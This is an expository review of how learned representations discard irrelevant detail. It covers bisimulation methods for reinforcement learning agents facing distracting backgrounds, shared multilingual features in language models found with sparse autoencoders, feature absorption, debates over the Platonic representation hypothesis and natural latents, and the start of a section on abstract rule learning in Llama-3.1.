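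Showing the models five solved examples instead of describing the rule almost never worked. For the conflict between object and word, the models identified the rule in 74 to 100 per cent of their explanations when asked what the examples had in common, but they then chose the written word in only 3 to 35 per cent of cases.

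## Agents that must ignore a distracting background

People showed the image classifiers what to ignore through labels, altered images or prompts. An agent that learns from rewards, such as a game-playing program or a robot learning to walk, gets less direct guidance. At each step, the agent chooses an action a in its current state s. The environment then gives a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its total reward over time. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full amount, where γ is a constant below 1. The expected total of these discounted rewards from a state onwards is that state's value.

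Rewards carry information about what is relevant, but a detail can matter long before it affects a reward. A key on the floor gives no reward, but the agent may need it to open the door that leads to one. A definition of irrelevance for agents therefore has to consider later consequences as well as immediate rewards.

### Grouping states by their consequences

Bisimulation is such a definition. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, state it as two conditions on a grouping of states. For any two states i and j in the same group, and for every action a,

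R(i, a) = R(j, a)

P(G | i, a) = P(G | j, a) for every group G

where P(G | i, a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in group G. The second condition refers to the groups that it helps to define, and this is how the definition looks ahead. Two states in one group pay the same now and lead to the same groups, whose members pay the same next, and so on. Giving every state its own group also satisfies both conditions, so the useful grouping is the coarsest one.

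Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five grid of cells, beside a screen that shows one of 1,000 frames. A state is a cell together with a frame, so there are 25,000 states. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the top right corner. The screen affects neither its movement nor its reward, so we can group all the states that share a cell, which leaves 25 groups. If the robot earned its reward anywhere in the right-hand column, its row would not matter either, and five groups would be enough.

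If the corner gives a reward only while the screen is green, the 25 groups no longer work, because the corner group contains both states that give a reward and states that don't. The number of groups needed depends on how the frames change. If each frame is chosen at random, the current colour matters only when the robot is already in the corner, so 26 groups are enough. If the frames play in a fixed loop with a single green one, all 25,000 states need separate groups, because each frame, including those that never give a reward, has a different waiting time until the next reward.

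### From groups to distances

Exact grouping is fragile. If one state pays 1 and another pays 1.001, they belong in different groups however alike they are otherwise. The graded version replaces groups with a distance:

d(i, j) = max over a of [(1 − c)|R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + cW]

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of next-state probabilities. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one set into the other. When each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

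Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so learned versions usually compare only what happens under the agent's current policy. Suppose the robot takes a shortest route to the rewarded corner and stays there, the screen is again irrelevant, and c is 0.9. The corner and a cell next to it differ by 1 in reward, and both lead to the corner, so their distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Neither a cell one step from the corner nor a cell two steps from it gives a reward, and their next states are 0.1 apart, so their distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Two frames seen from the same cell have a distance of 0.

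This simplification can fail to distinguish states that require different actions. The cell to the left of the corner and the cell below it are both one step from the corner, so the distance between them is also 0, although the robot must go right from one and up from the other. The full definition distinguishes them because it compares the states action by action.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network, the encoder, to turn images into representations whose distances match this measure. For random pairs of remembered moments i and j, training reduced

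(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW)²

where z is the representation, r is the reward, and W compares the next representations that a second network predicts. They called the method deep bisimulation for control (DBC). The encoder also learned from errors in the agent's value estimates. Since these estimates depend on the action, they can separate states such as the two cells beside the corner.

They also proved that merging states within a distance ε changes the best achievable value by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). If γ and c are both 0.9 and ε is 0.001, this bound is 0.2. With rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 10, so the error is small, but keeping it small requires a very small ε.

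In the main tests, the agent controlled simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, from images alone. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs the images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the body, DBC did substantially better than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive training. In a simulated highway drive, DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and its own next representation. But DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP, and the learning curves for the drive came from only three training runs per method.

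### Which part of the method helps

DBC has done much worse in later comparisons. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that learn distances between states, including DBC, against two baselines that don't, DeepMDP and the standard reinforcement learning algorithm SAC. They used 370 combinations of task and noise. In 20 tasks the agent received the body's positions and speeds as numbers, mixed with random numbers, and in 14 it received images.

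Earlier studies mostly reported only how much reward an agent earned, which does not show whether its encoder ignores the background. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured a denoising factor,

(N − P)/(N + P)

where P is the average distance between representations of the same underlying state with different noise, and N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen states. If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. It reaches 1 when noise makes no difference to the representation.

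DBC consistently did worst, while both baselines were competitive. SimSR did best on the numerical tasks, but much of its success came from two components that other methods can use without learning distances. These are self-prediction, which trains a representation to predict its own next value, and normalisation, which keeps representations at a standard scale. Adding a common form of normalisation to DeepMDP brought it close to SimSR, as these scores out of 1,000 show.

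| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalised | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, hard turn | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Quadruped, run | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Hopper, hop | 31 | 195 | 234 |

Luo and colleagues also trained a separate encoder using only the distance loss, while a SAC agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained by self-prediction. Adding the distance loss to self-prediction generally gave no improvement.

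These results are evidence against matching distances more than against bisimulation. DeepMDP trains a model to predict the reward and the next representation, which turns the two conditions that define bisimulation into training tasks. A representation that keeps every detail satisfies both conditions, so neither requires the encoder to discard anything. Predicting the next representation may still filter out random noise in practice because noise is hard to predict.

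Many earlier tests were easier than they looked, because the usual distraction, greyscale video, was hardly harder than a plain background. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition. Every method struggled when agents trained against one fixed picture and were tested against a different one. An agent that sees only one background during training has little evidence that the background can change.

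### Predicting without redrawing the image

Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, learns a world model that predicts what will follow each action, and improves its policy using predicted sequences of events. The model's representation has to contain enough information to reconstruct each image, so for the robot beside the screen, it would have to include the video frame on the screen.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, replace the redrawing with a contest between two predictors. The first predicts the next representation from the current representation and action. The second, the adversary, uses the whole history of images and actions. Training the encoder and the first predictor maximises the average of

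log p(z′ | z, a) − log q(z′ | history) + log p(r | z, a)

where z′ is the next representation, p is the model's probability and q is the adversary's. If the adversary predicts z′ better, the current representation has lost something that its own future depends on, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. The last term ensures that the representation can predict rewards.

Freed and colleagues prove that when a perfect score is possible, a representation that achieves it is a bisimulation. It need not be the coarsest one, because a representation that keeps the full history can score just as well. The pressure to discard detail comes from adding fixed noise to a fixed-length representation, which limits how much information it can carry. This is a separate design choice that the theory does not cover.

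The VIBES method was tested on six tasks with background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera. The agents had not seen the test videos before. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, the next best method | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

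The version with reconstruction shares the architecture of VIBES, so comparing the two gives the fairest test of the training objective. VIBES keeps most of its gain over that version without the adversary, when it only predicts rewards and its own next representation. This agrees with what Luo and colleagues found. However, the version with reconstruction did better on the walking task, averaging 639 against 574 for VIBES.

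In a robot-arm experiment, Freed and colleagues measured how much of the background the representations kept. For each image, they found the five most similar representations from other episodes and checked whether these shared its background, which was one of 88 indoor scenes. In the cube-lifting task, 8 per cent shared it for VIBES and 41 per cent for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1 per cent, so VIBES had not removed it completely. Yet DreamerV3, with about three times as many parameters, performed the tasks at least as well. A large enough model, like a factorised representation, can keep the background without performing worse.

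In a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target, VIBES also gave similar representations to scenes that differed only in how far the arm and target had been rotated together. The same movements solve the task in all of these scenes, so the representation had dropped their orientation as well as the distractions.

### Longer actions, coarser states

The details an agent needs also depend on what counts as an action. A driver whose next action is "turn left" must know which lane the car is in, while one whose next action is "drive to the shop" can leave lanes until later. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) extends bisimulation to skills, which are policies that run for several steps. Two states belong in the same group if they offer the same skills and if each skill has the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to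 each group from either state.

Suppose the robot on the 25 cells has four skills, each of which takes it to a different corner in exactly eight steps, waiting there if it arrives early. If it earns a reward only for where it stands when a skill ends, every cell offers the same four outcomes, so the planner can treat all 25 cells as one group. The robot still has to know its cell, but only at a lower level, in the policy that carries out each skill.

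Huang and colleagues prove that joining skills end to end never requires a finer grouping and may allow a coarser one. The proof does not cover every kind of longer skill. To test the pattern in practice, they trained agents with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They limited the planner's information by keeping each number in its representation between −1 and 1 and adding noise of standard deviation σ. Each number could then carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, which is 3.3 bits when σ is 0.1 and 1.2 bits when it is 0.5. As the limit tightened, agents with the shortest skills failed first and those with the longest failed last.

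A probe recovered the robot's position more accurately from a representation learned with 20-step skills (R² of 0.98) than from one learned with 5-step skills (R² of 0.90), even though the first carried an estimated 56 bits and the second 121. At equal numbers of bits, representations learned with longer skills kept more information about position and less about joint angles and speeds, whose effects fade before a long skill ends.

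The method is good at solving tasks, but not the best. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on average across five mazes and a cube-moving task, compared with 71 per cent for the best method that learned values directly. On the cube task it succeeded in only 25 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the best alternative.

### How much to drop, and when

The coarsest exact bisimulation may not be very coarse. An agent can also accept some error in return for a simpler problem, and Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for choosing how much. The rule rests on a bound:

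error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the real one. If γ is 0.9, the abstraction error is 0.05 and the learning error starts at 0.5, the bound starts at 5.5. Practice that reduces the learning error to 0.05 lowers the bound to 1, but even perfect learning could only lower it to 0.5. Rosas's rule is to start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

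To build the abstractions, Rosas minimises

bits about states + λ × bits about actions + β × distortion

The distortion compares rewards and next states, as the bisimulation distance does. A low β gives a coarse abstraction, and raising β refines it. Unlike the information bottleneck, this objective measures information about states and actions separately, so it can show which of the two an agent can drop for a given task.

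Rosas tested the method on three small tasks: navigating four rooms, driving a taxi to collect and deliver a passenger, and fetching a key to open a door. The table compares the share of each task's state-action pairs that three kinds of abstraction keep. The adaptive figures are for the first abstraction that performed optimally, with bits converted into an effective number of pairs.

| Task | State-action pairs | State bisimulation | Actions may change labels | Adaptive |
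|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact state bisimulation did not shrink any of the tasks. Allowing matched states to use different action labels helps because mirror-image states can then be merged. In the 25-cell example, "right" from the cell beside the corner would match "up" from the cell below the corner, and the 25 groups would shrink to 15. The adaptive abstractions were coarser still because choosing the best action does not require knowing every value exactly. Most of the reduction came from states in the four rooms and from actions in the taxi task, while the door task allowed both.

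These tasks are small enough to write out as complete tables, so a planner can calculate the distortion from the true rewards and transitions. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to estimate it from experience, and the results for DBC suggest this could be difficult.

### Rare rewards and new goals

A representation based on rewards has no information for telling states apart until the agent receives a reward. If the robot has never reached the rewarded corner, all its experiences have the same reward, and a distance of 0 between every pair of states fits them perfectly. The encoder may then merge all 25 cells, which makes the corner harder to find. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) analyses this collapse and tests remedies such as normalising the representation and adding rewards that the agent generates itself. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation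 Metric* (2026) replaces differences in actual reward with differences in predicted reward, and proves that the average distance then stays above zero.

Other methods learn without rewards, but they keep different details. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), for example, builds representations around what the agent can control. The table shows how each approach applies to the robot beside the screen.

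| What trains the representation | Keeps the frame? | Before any reward | If a new reward depends on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and their consequences | No | May merge every state | Must learn again |
| Reconstructing images | Yes | Learns cell and frame | Has the detail, if there was room for it |
| Predicting its own next value | If the frame is predictable | Learns, but may favour the background | Depends on what it kept |
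| What the agent's actions can change | No | Learns the cell | Must learn again |

An agent that ignores whatever it cannot control may discard information that affects its reward. Freed and colleagues suggest that this is why many methods do badly on the reaching task, where the target's position determines the reward but no action can move the target.

A model trained by self-prediction can do well by representing a still background and neglecting the moving parts, because the background is the easiest thing in an image to predict. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) found this kind of sensitivity to the background in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a pretrained image network. They added an encoder trained to match bisimulation distances that omit the reward term.

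Without rewards, the definition allows all states to be merged into one group. Every action then leads to that group, so the second condition holds. Toso and colleagues avoid this by requiring the representation to vary between states, but they exempt the direction in which the pretrained features vary most, because in their maze that direction mostly followed the background. The researchers therefore used their own observation to supply some of the information about what to ignore that rewards would otherwise provide.

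In the maze, DINO-WM reached 80 per cent of its goals on the original background and 48 per cent after the most damaging change, while the new model reached 78 per cent in both cases. In an object-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, the new model reached 36 per cent before any visual change, against 48 for DINO-WM, but averaged about 33 per cent across five visual changes, against about 25 for DINO-WM. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts per condition. Both models plan towards an image of the goal, so they can pursue new goals without new rewards or retraining. But dropping rewards gives a weaker guarantee, in which the possible error grows with the number of steps planned.

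Reward-based representations can also transfer to some new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on walking, froze it, and used it to teach the same simulated body to stand and run. They prove that this works when the new reward depends only on things that also influenced the old one. The same encoder would not help a robot pick up objects, because objects have no effect on a reward for walking.

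Huang and colleagues take a middle course by training one encoder for many goals. The network that predicts rewards receives the goal, but the encoder does not, so the encoder has to keep whatever any training goal might require. The encoder can still drop the frame on the screen if no training goal depends on it.

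## Concepts that language models share across languages and with each other

A language model has to predict the next token of text in every language in its training data. Only part of this task depends on the language. The opposite of "small" is the same concept in English and French, but the model has to write "large" in an English sentence and "grand" in a French one. It could learn each language separately, or it could use one representation of smallness for all of them and also keep track of which language it is using.

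### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only the concepts a researcher thought to label. Single neurons are not much help either, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders look for recurring directions in a model's activity without labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the standard version as

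f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

where a is the model's activity for one token and σ is usually ReLU. The list f is much longer than a. Training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible while penalising the total of f, so nearly all its entries are zero for any one token. Each entry is called a feature, and a column of W₂ gives the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

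A closely related method, the transcoder, predicts what a layer's neurons will output instead of rebuilding the activity it receives. Researchers can therefore put it in the neurons' place and trace how one feature affects another.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They gave the model an unfinished sentence, in English, French and Chinese, to complete with the opposite of "small". Some features responded to smallness, some to the request for an opposite, and some to the language. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

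They then intervened on each part separately.

- They suppressed the features for "opposite" and added features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the early features that track the language. The answer changed language and kept its meaning.

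This is a factorised representation of three variables, and the interventions show that the model uses it. However, the swap from "opposite" to "synonym" needed six times the features' normal strength, and began to work at about four times in every language. The diagrams also miss part of an important step, from "opposite" to "large", which seems to run partly through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The method does not trace attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.

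A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. The overlap between two versions was the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers and much smaller in the first and last. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Only two models were compared, so it is hard to be sure that size caused the increase.

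The overlap between the features active in a text and in its translation also increases with the length of the text. This could happen because longer texts give stray features more chances to activate, so Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first ones, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller language-neutral representation as it reads. Anthropic calls this finding preliminary.

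### Does the common format lean towards English?

Several studies suggest that the representations language models share across languages are closer to English than to other languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that when a model is about to produce a content word in another language, a representation close to the English word often appears first. Researchers could also steer non-English sentences more effectively with directions derived from English than with directions derived from the sentences' own language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tracked the representations of 1,000 sentences in each of five languages through the layers of LLaMA3-8B. The languages started in separate regions, moved towards the English region in the middle layers, and separated again near the output. Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others.

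Lindsey and colleagues consider the features in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku genuinely multilingual, but with English as the default output. The shared features for "large" often act more strongly on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features.

English dominates the training data of most such models, so these results cannot show whether a shared format needs a dominant language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 per cent of the data. They counted how often each feature was active in each language, then computed the entropy of the languages' shares, scaled from 0 to 1. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only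 one language, 0.43 if its activity is split evenly between two, and 1 if it is spread evenly across all five.

In every training mixture, the entropy scores were highest in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on only the other four languages, so a shared format does not require English. It may require depth, because the scores in a four-layer model did not rise and fall this way. The entropy score does not distinguish shared meaning from shared trivia, since a feature for numerals would also score close to 1. Tracing individual sentences gave better evidence, and clusters of multilingual features again formed mainly in the middle layers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports a similar result for grammar, in which abstractions learned from unbalanced training data carried over between languages just as well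 as those learned from balanced data.

Because models share concepts across languages, a second language in the training data can affect how a model represents a concept even when the question and answer are both in English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It measured where English concepts such as "wedding dress" fell along 50 contrasts in meaning. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts more than repeating English-only training with a different random seed did. Different second languages could move the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

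### Features at the wrong level of generality

All the feature counts above depend on the tool dividing a model's activity into sensible features. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a property that has a definite answer, the first letter of a word. They compared linear probes with hundreds of sparse autoencoders, most trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. No autoencoder's features identified first letters as well as the probes did.

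One reason is feature splitting, where a general feature breaks into narrower ones. In one autoencoder, words starting with L had two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Splits like this are fairly harmless, because both halves are easy to recognise and together cover the letter.

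Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another autoencoder had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction for S as the main feature's was, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S signal. Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter, while removing only the part of its direction that doesn't signal S had no significant effect.

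Training favors this arrangement because it lowers the penalty on total activity. Suppose every S word produces a component of length 1 in one direction, and "short" adds a component of length 1 at right angles to the first. If every feature's direction also has length 1, two arrangements reconstruct the activity perfectly.

| Word | Arrangement | "Starts with S" | "Short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
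| Other S words | Either | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short" | Separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Short" | Absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second arrangement, the "short" feature points along the diagonal between the two components, and the diagonal of a unit square has length 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. In a simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one depended on another.

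Concepts at different levels of generality are related in this way. Every poodle is a dog, so a feature for "dog" can stay inactive on poodles without making the reconstruction worse. The same could happen across languages. If a feature for the French word "petit" absorbed the general feature for smallness, the count of shared features would understate how language-neutral the model is.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature accounts for most of the effect. Changing the size or sparsity did not solve the problem. They suggest several fixes but tested none of them. One is to train a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, which in earlier work split a feature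 for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Another is a penalty that allows for hierarchies. It might also be possible to detect absorption, because it creates a mismatch between what activates a feature and the direction that feature adds.

### Do different models reach the same concepts?

Two models have different numbers of units and no common axes, so researchers usually compare how each arranges the same items. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model. Their alignment score is the average share of the ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01 (10/1,023).

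The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. They suggest three causes: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The first cause fits Park's finding that small transformers became more alike as they learned more tasks about cities.

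They back this up with a proof for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain contrastive networks learn to make the similarity of two observations, a and b, equal to

log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together in time. If beaches and waves occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 1.39 for the pictures and 1.39 for the words, so both networks end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, though, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture readily conveys a belief in free speech. The highest score they found was 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours in ten, and they left open whether to call that strong.

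### What the alignment score picks up

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some measures, including the CKA that Park used, rise with the number of units even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole analysis each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), setting negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.14.

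After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours also did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure.

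Even the neighbours may match only roughly. Among 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car picture may simply be the only other picture of a car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The table gives scores for DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLlama, a language model.

| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 pairs | Among 15 million pairs |
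|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more candidates, the vision model might find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, so both matches improve but they differ from each other. In the larger collections, two vision models or two language models stayed much better aligned than a vision model and a language model, so the measure does not simply break down. Alignment between vision and language was also stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is itself agreement about broad categories.

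Longer captions made vision and language models more similar only up to 100 to 250 words. Even with detailed captions, vision and language models were 51 to 58 per cent as similar as vision models were to each other, measured by the full ranking of distances between pictures. Each kind of model represents fine detail consistently, but the two kinds arrange it differently. When Koepke and colleagues ranked language models by reasoning tests, newer models also fell below the original trend, although the trend partly continued for tests closer to text prediction.

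Some objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. If a pattern of activity occurs both for horses and for cows seen at dusk, the correlations are the same whether it represents "horse" and is sometimes wrong or represents "horse or cow at dusk" and is always right.

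### Training pairs that decide what counts as detail

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) respond to the critics with a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give paired inputs similar representations while keeping their representations varied overall. They prove that an image network and a text network, trained separately, learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs link the same states of the world, each input identifies its state completely, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation.

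The choice of pairs determines what the network treats as irrelevant. Two people's captions of one scene have only the scene in common, so the network learns to ignore wording. Two fragments of the same caption also share wording, so the network may use some directions in its representation for wording, which no picture network can match. In a representation with ten directions, each scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared mismatch between unrelated networks is 20. Using three directions for wording makes the mismatch at least 6, whatever the picture network has learned. Balestriero and LeCun group next-token prediction with methods that pair fragments of the same text, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

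They trained a text network with 109 million parameters on descriptions of web images. It scored 0.184 on the original test of 1,024 pairs, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. On the same texts, training with different descriptions of one scene needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same score. This is good evidence that training pairs matter more for alignment than size. But Koepke and colleagues found that this test measures broad categories, so the higher score does not show that the networks represent fine detail in similar ways.

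### When one learner's concept must translate into another's

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many kinds of learner in the same environment, including people and machines, will come to use roughly the same concepts because of how the environment is structured. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a more limited result in *Natural Latents*. It concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and it holds under three conditions.

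- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- Each has a latent variable that explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known. This is called mediation.
- Alice's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. This is called redundancy.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it must be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. This is because Alice's variable can be read from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it contains only what they have in common, and Bob's variable contains all of that.

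Given the first two conditions, redundancy is also the only way to guarantee a translation. Bob can use X₁ as the latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable has to be a function of X₂ as well.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region carry almost no information about those in a distant one. The same reasoning applies to two photographs of one coloured shape at unrelated sizes. Each photograph shows the shape and the colour, and nothing else connects them, so shape and colour together are a natural latent. The theorem guarantees that Bob has this shared information, but it allows him to keep other details too, such as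 the size in the first photograph.

The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, and knowing it for one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it for the other. For two observations, the theorem's bound is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So any variable that explains the connection between the batches, such as the coin's bias, must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common.

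Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem does not require the translation to be simple. In the photograph example, the scrambled representation of shape and colour is also a natural latent, because it can be converted exactly into the factorised one. Two learners could therefore hold equivalent variables even though a linear probe for shape works on one and fails on the other.

Wentworth and Lorell do not test the theorem on trained networks. They cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge in practice, but the later results make that evidence look weaker. The theorem's conditions suggest why models of pictures and models of captions might agree only to a limited extent. A car's pose is visible in a picture but usually missing from the caption, so it fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that a language model has a matching variable.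 Missing detail cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remained when Koepke and colleagues used long, detailed captions. A direct test would take a variable that one network represents, check whether it can be recovered from each of two observations separately, and look for it in a second network trained to make the same predictions.

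## A language model that applies a rule to arbitrary words

The features for smallness in Claude 3.5 Haiku are independent of language, but they still depend on what words mean. Other rules apply whatever the words mean, as in this prompt made of random word fragments.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example 2 | ptest | yi | ptest |
| To complete | ks | ixe | ? |

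The answer is "ks", because the third word repeats the first in both examples (the ABA rule). Under the ABB rule, the third word repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". In 1999, Marcus and colleagues studied this kind of rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the task to Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. (This is a different Yang from the one who solved the linear network for shape and colour.) After two examples, the model answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

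To work out the rule, the model only needs to identify which words are the same and which are different. Since the researchers picked the words at random, the model cannot rely on having seen them together before. But it cannot merge all ABA prompts into a single representation, because it must still have a particular word, such as "ks", available to write at the end.

### What an attention head does

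A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, and attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total.

For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all short lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and the better they match, the more weight that token gets. If q is the query and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

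weight on token j = e^(q · kⱼ) / (sum of e^(q · kᵢ) over all the tokens i)

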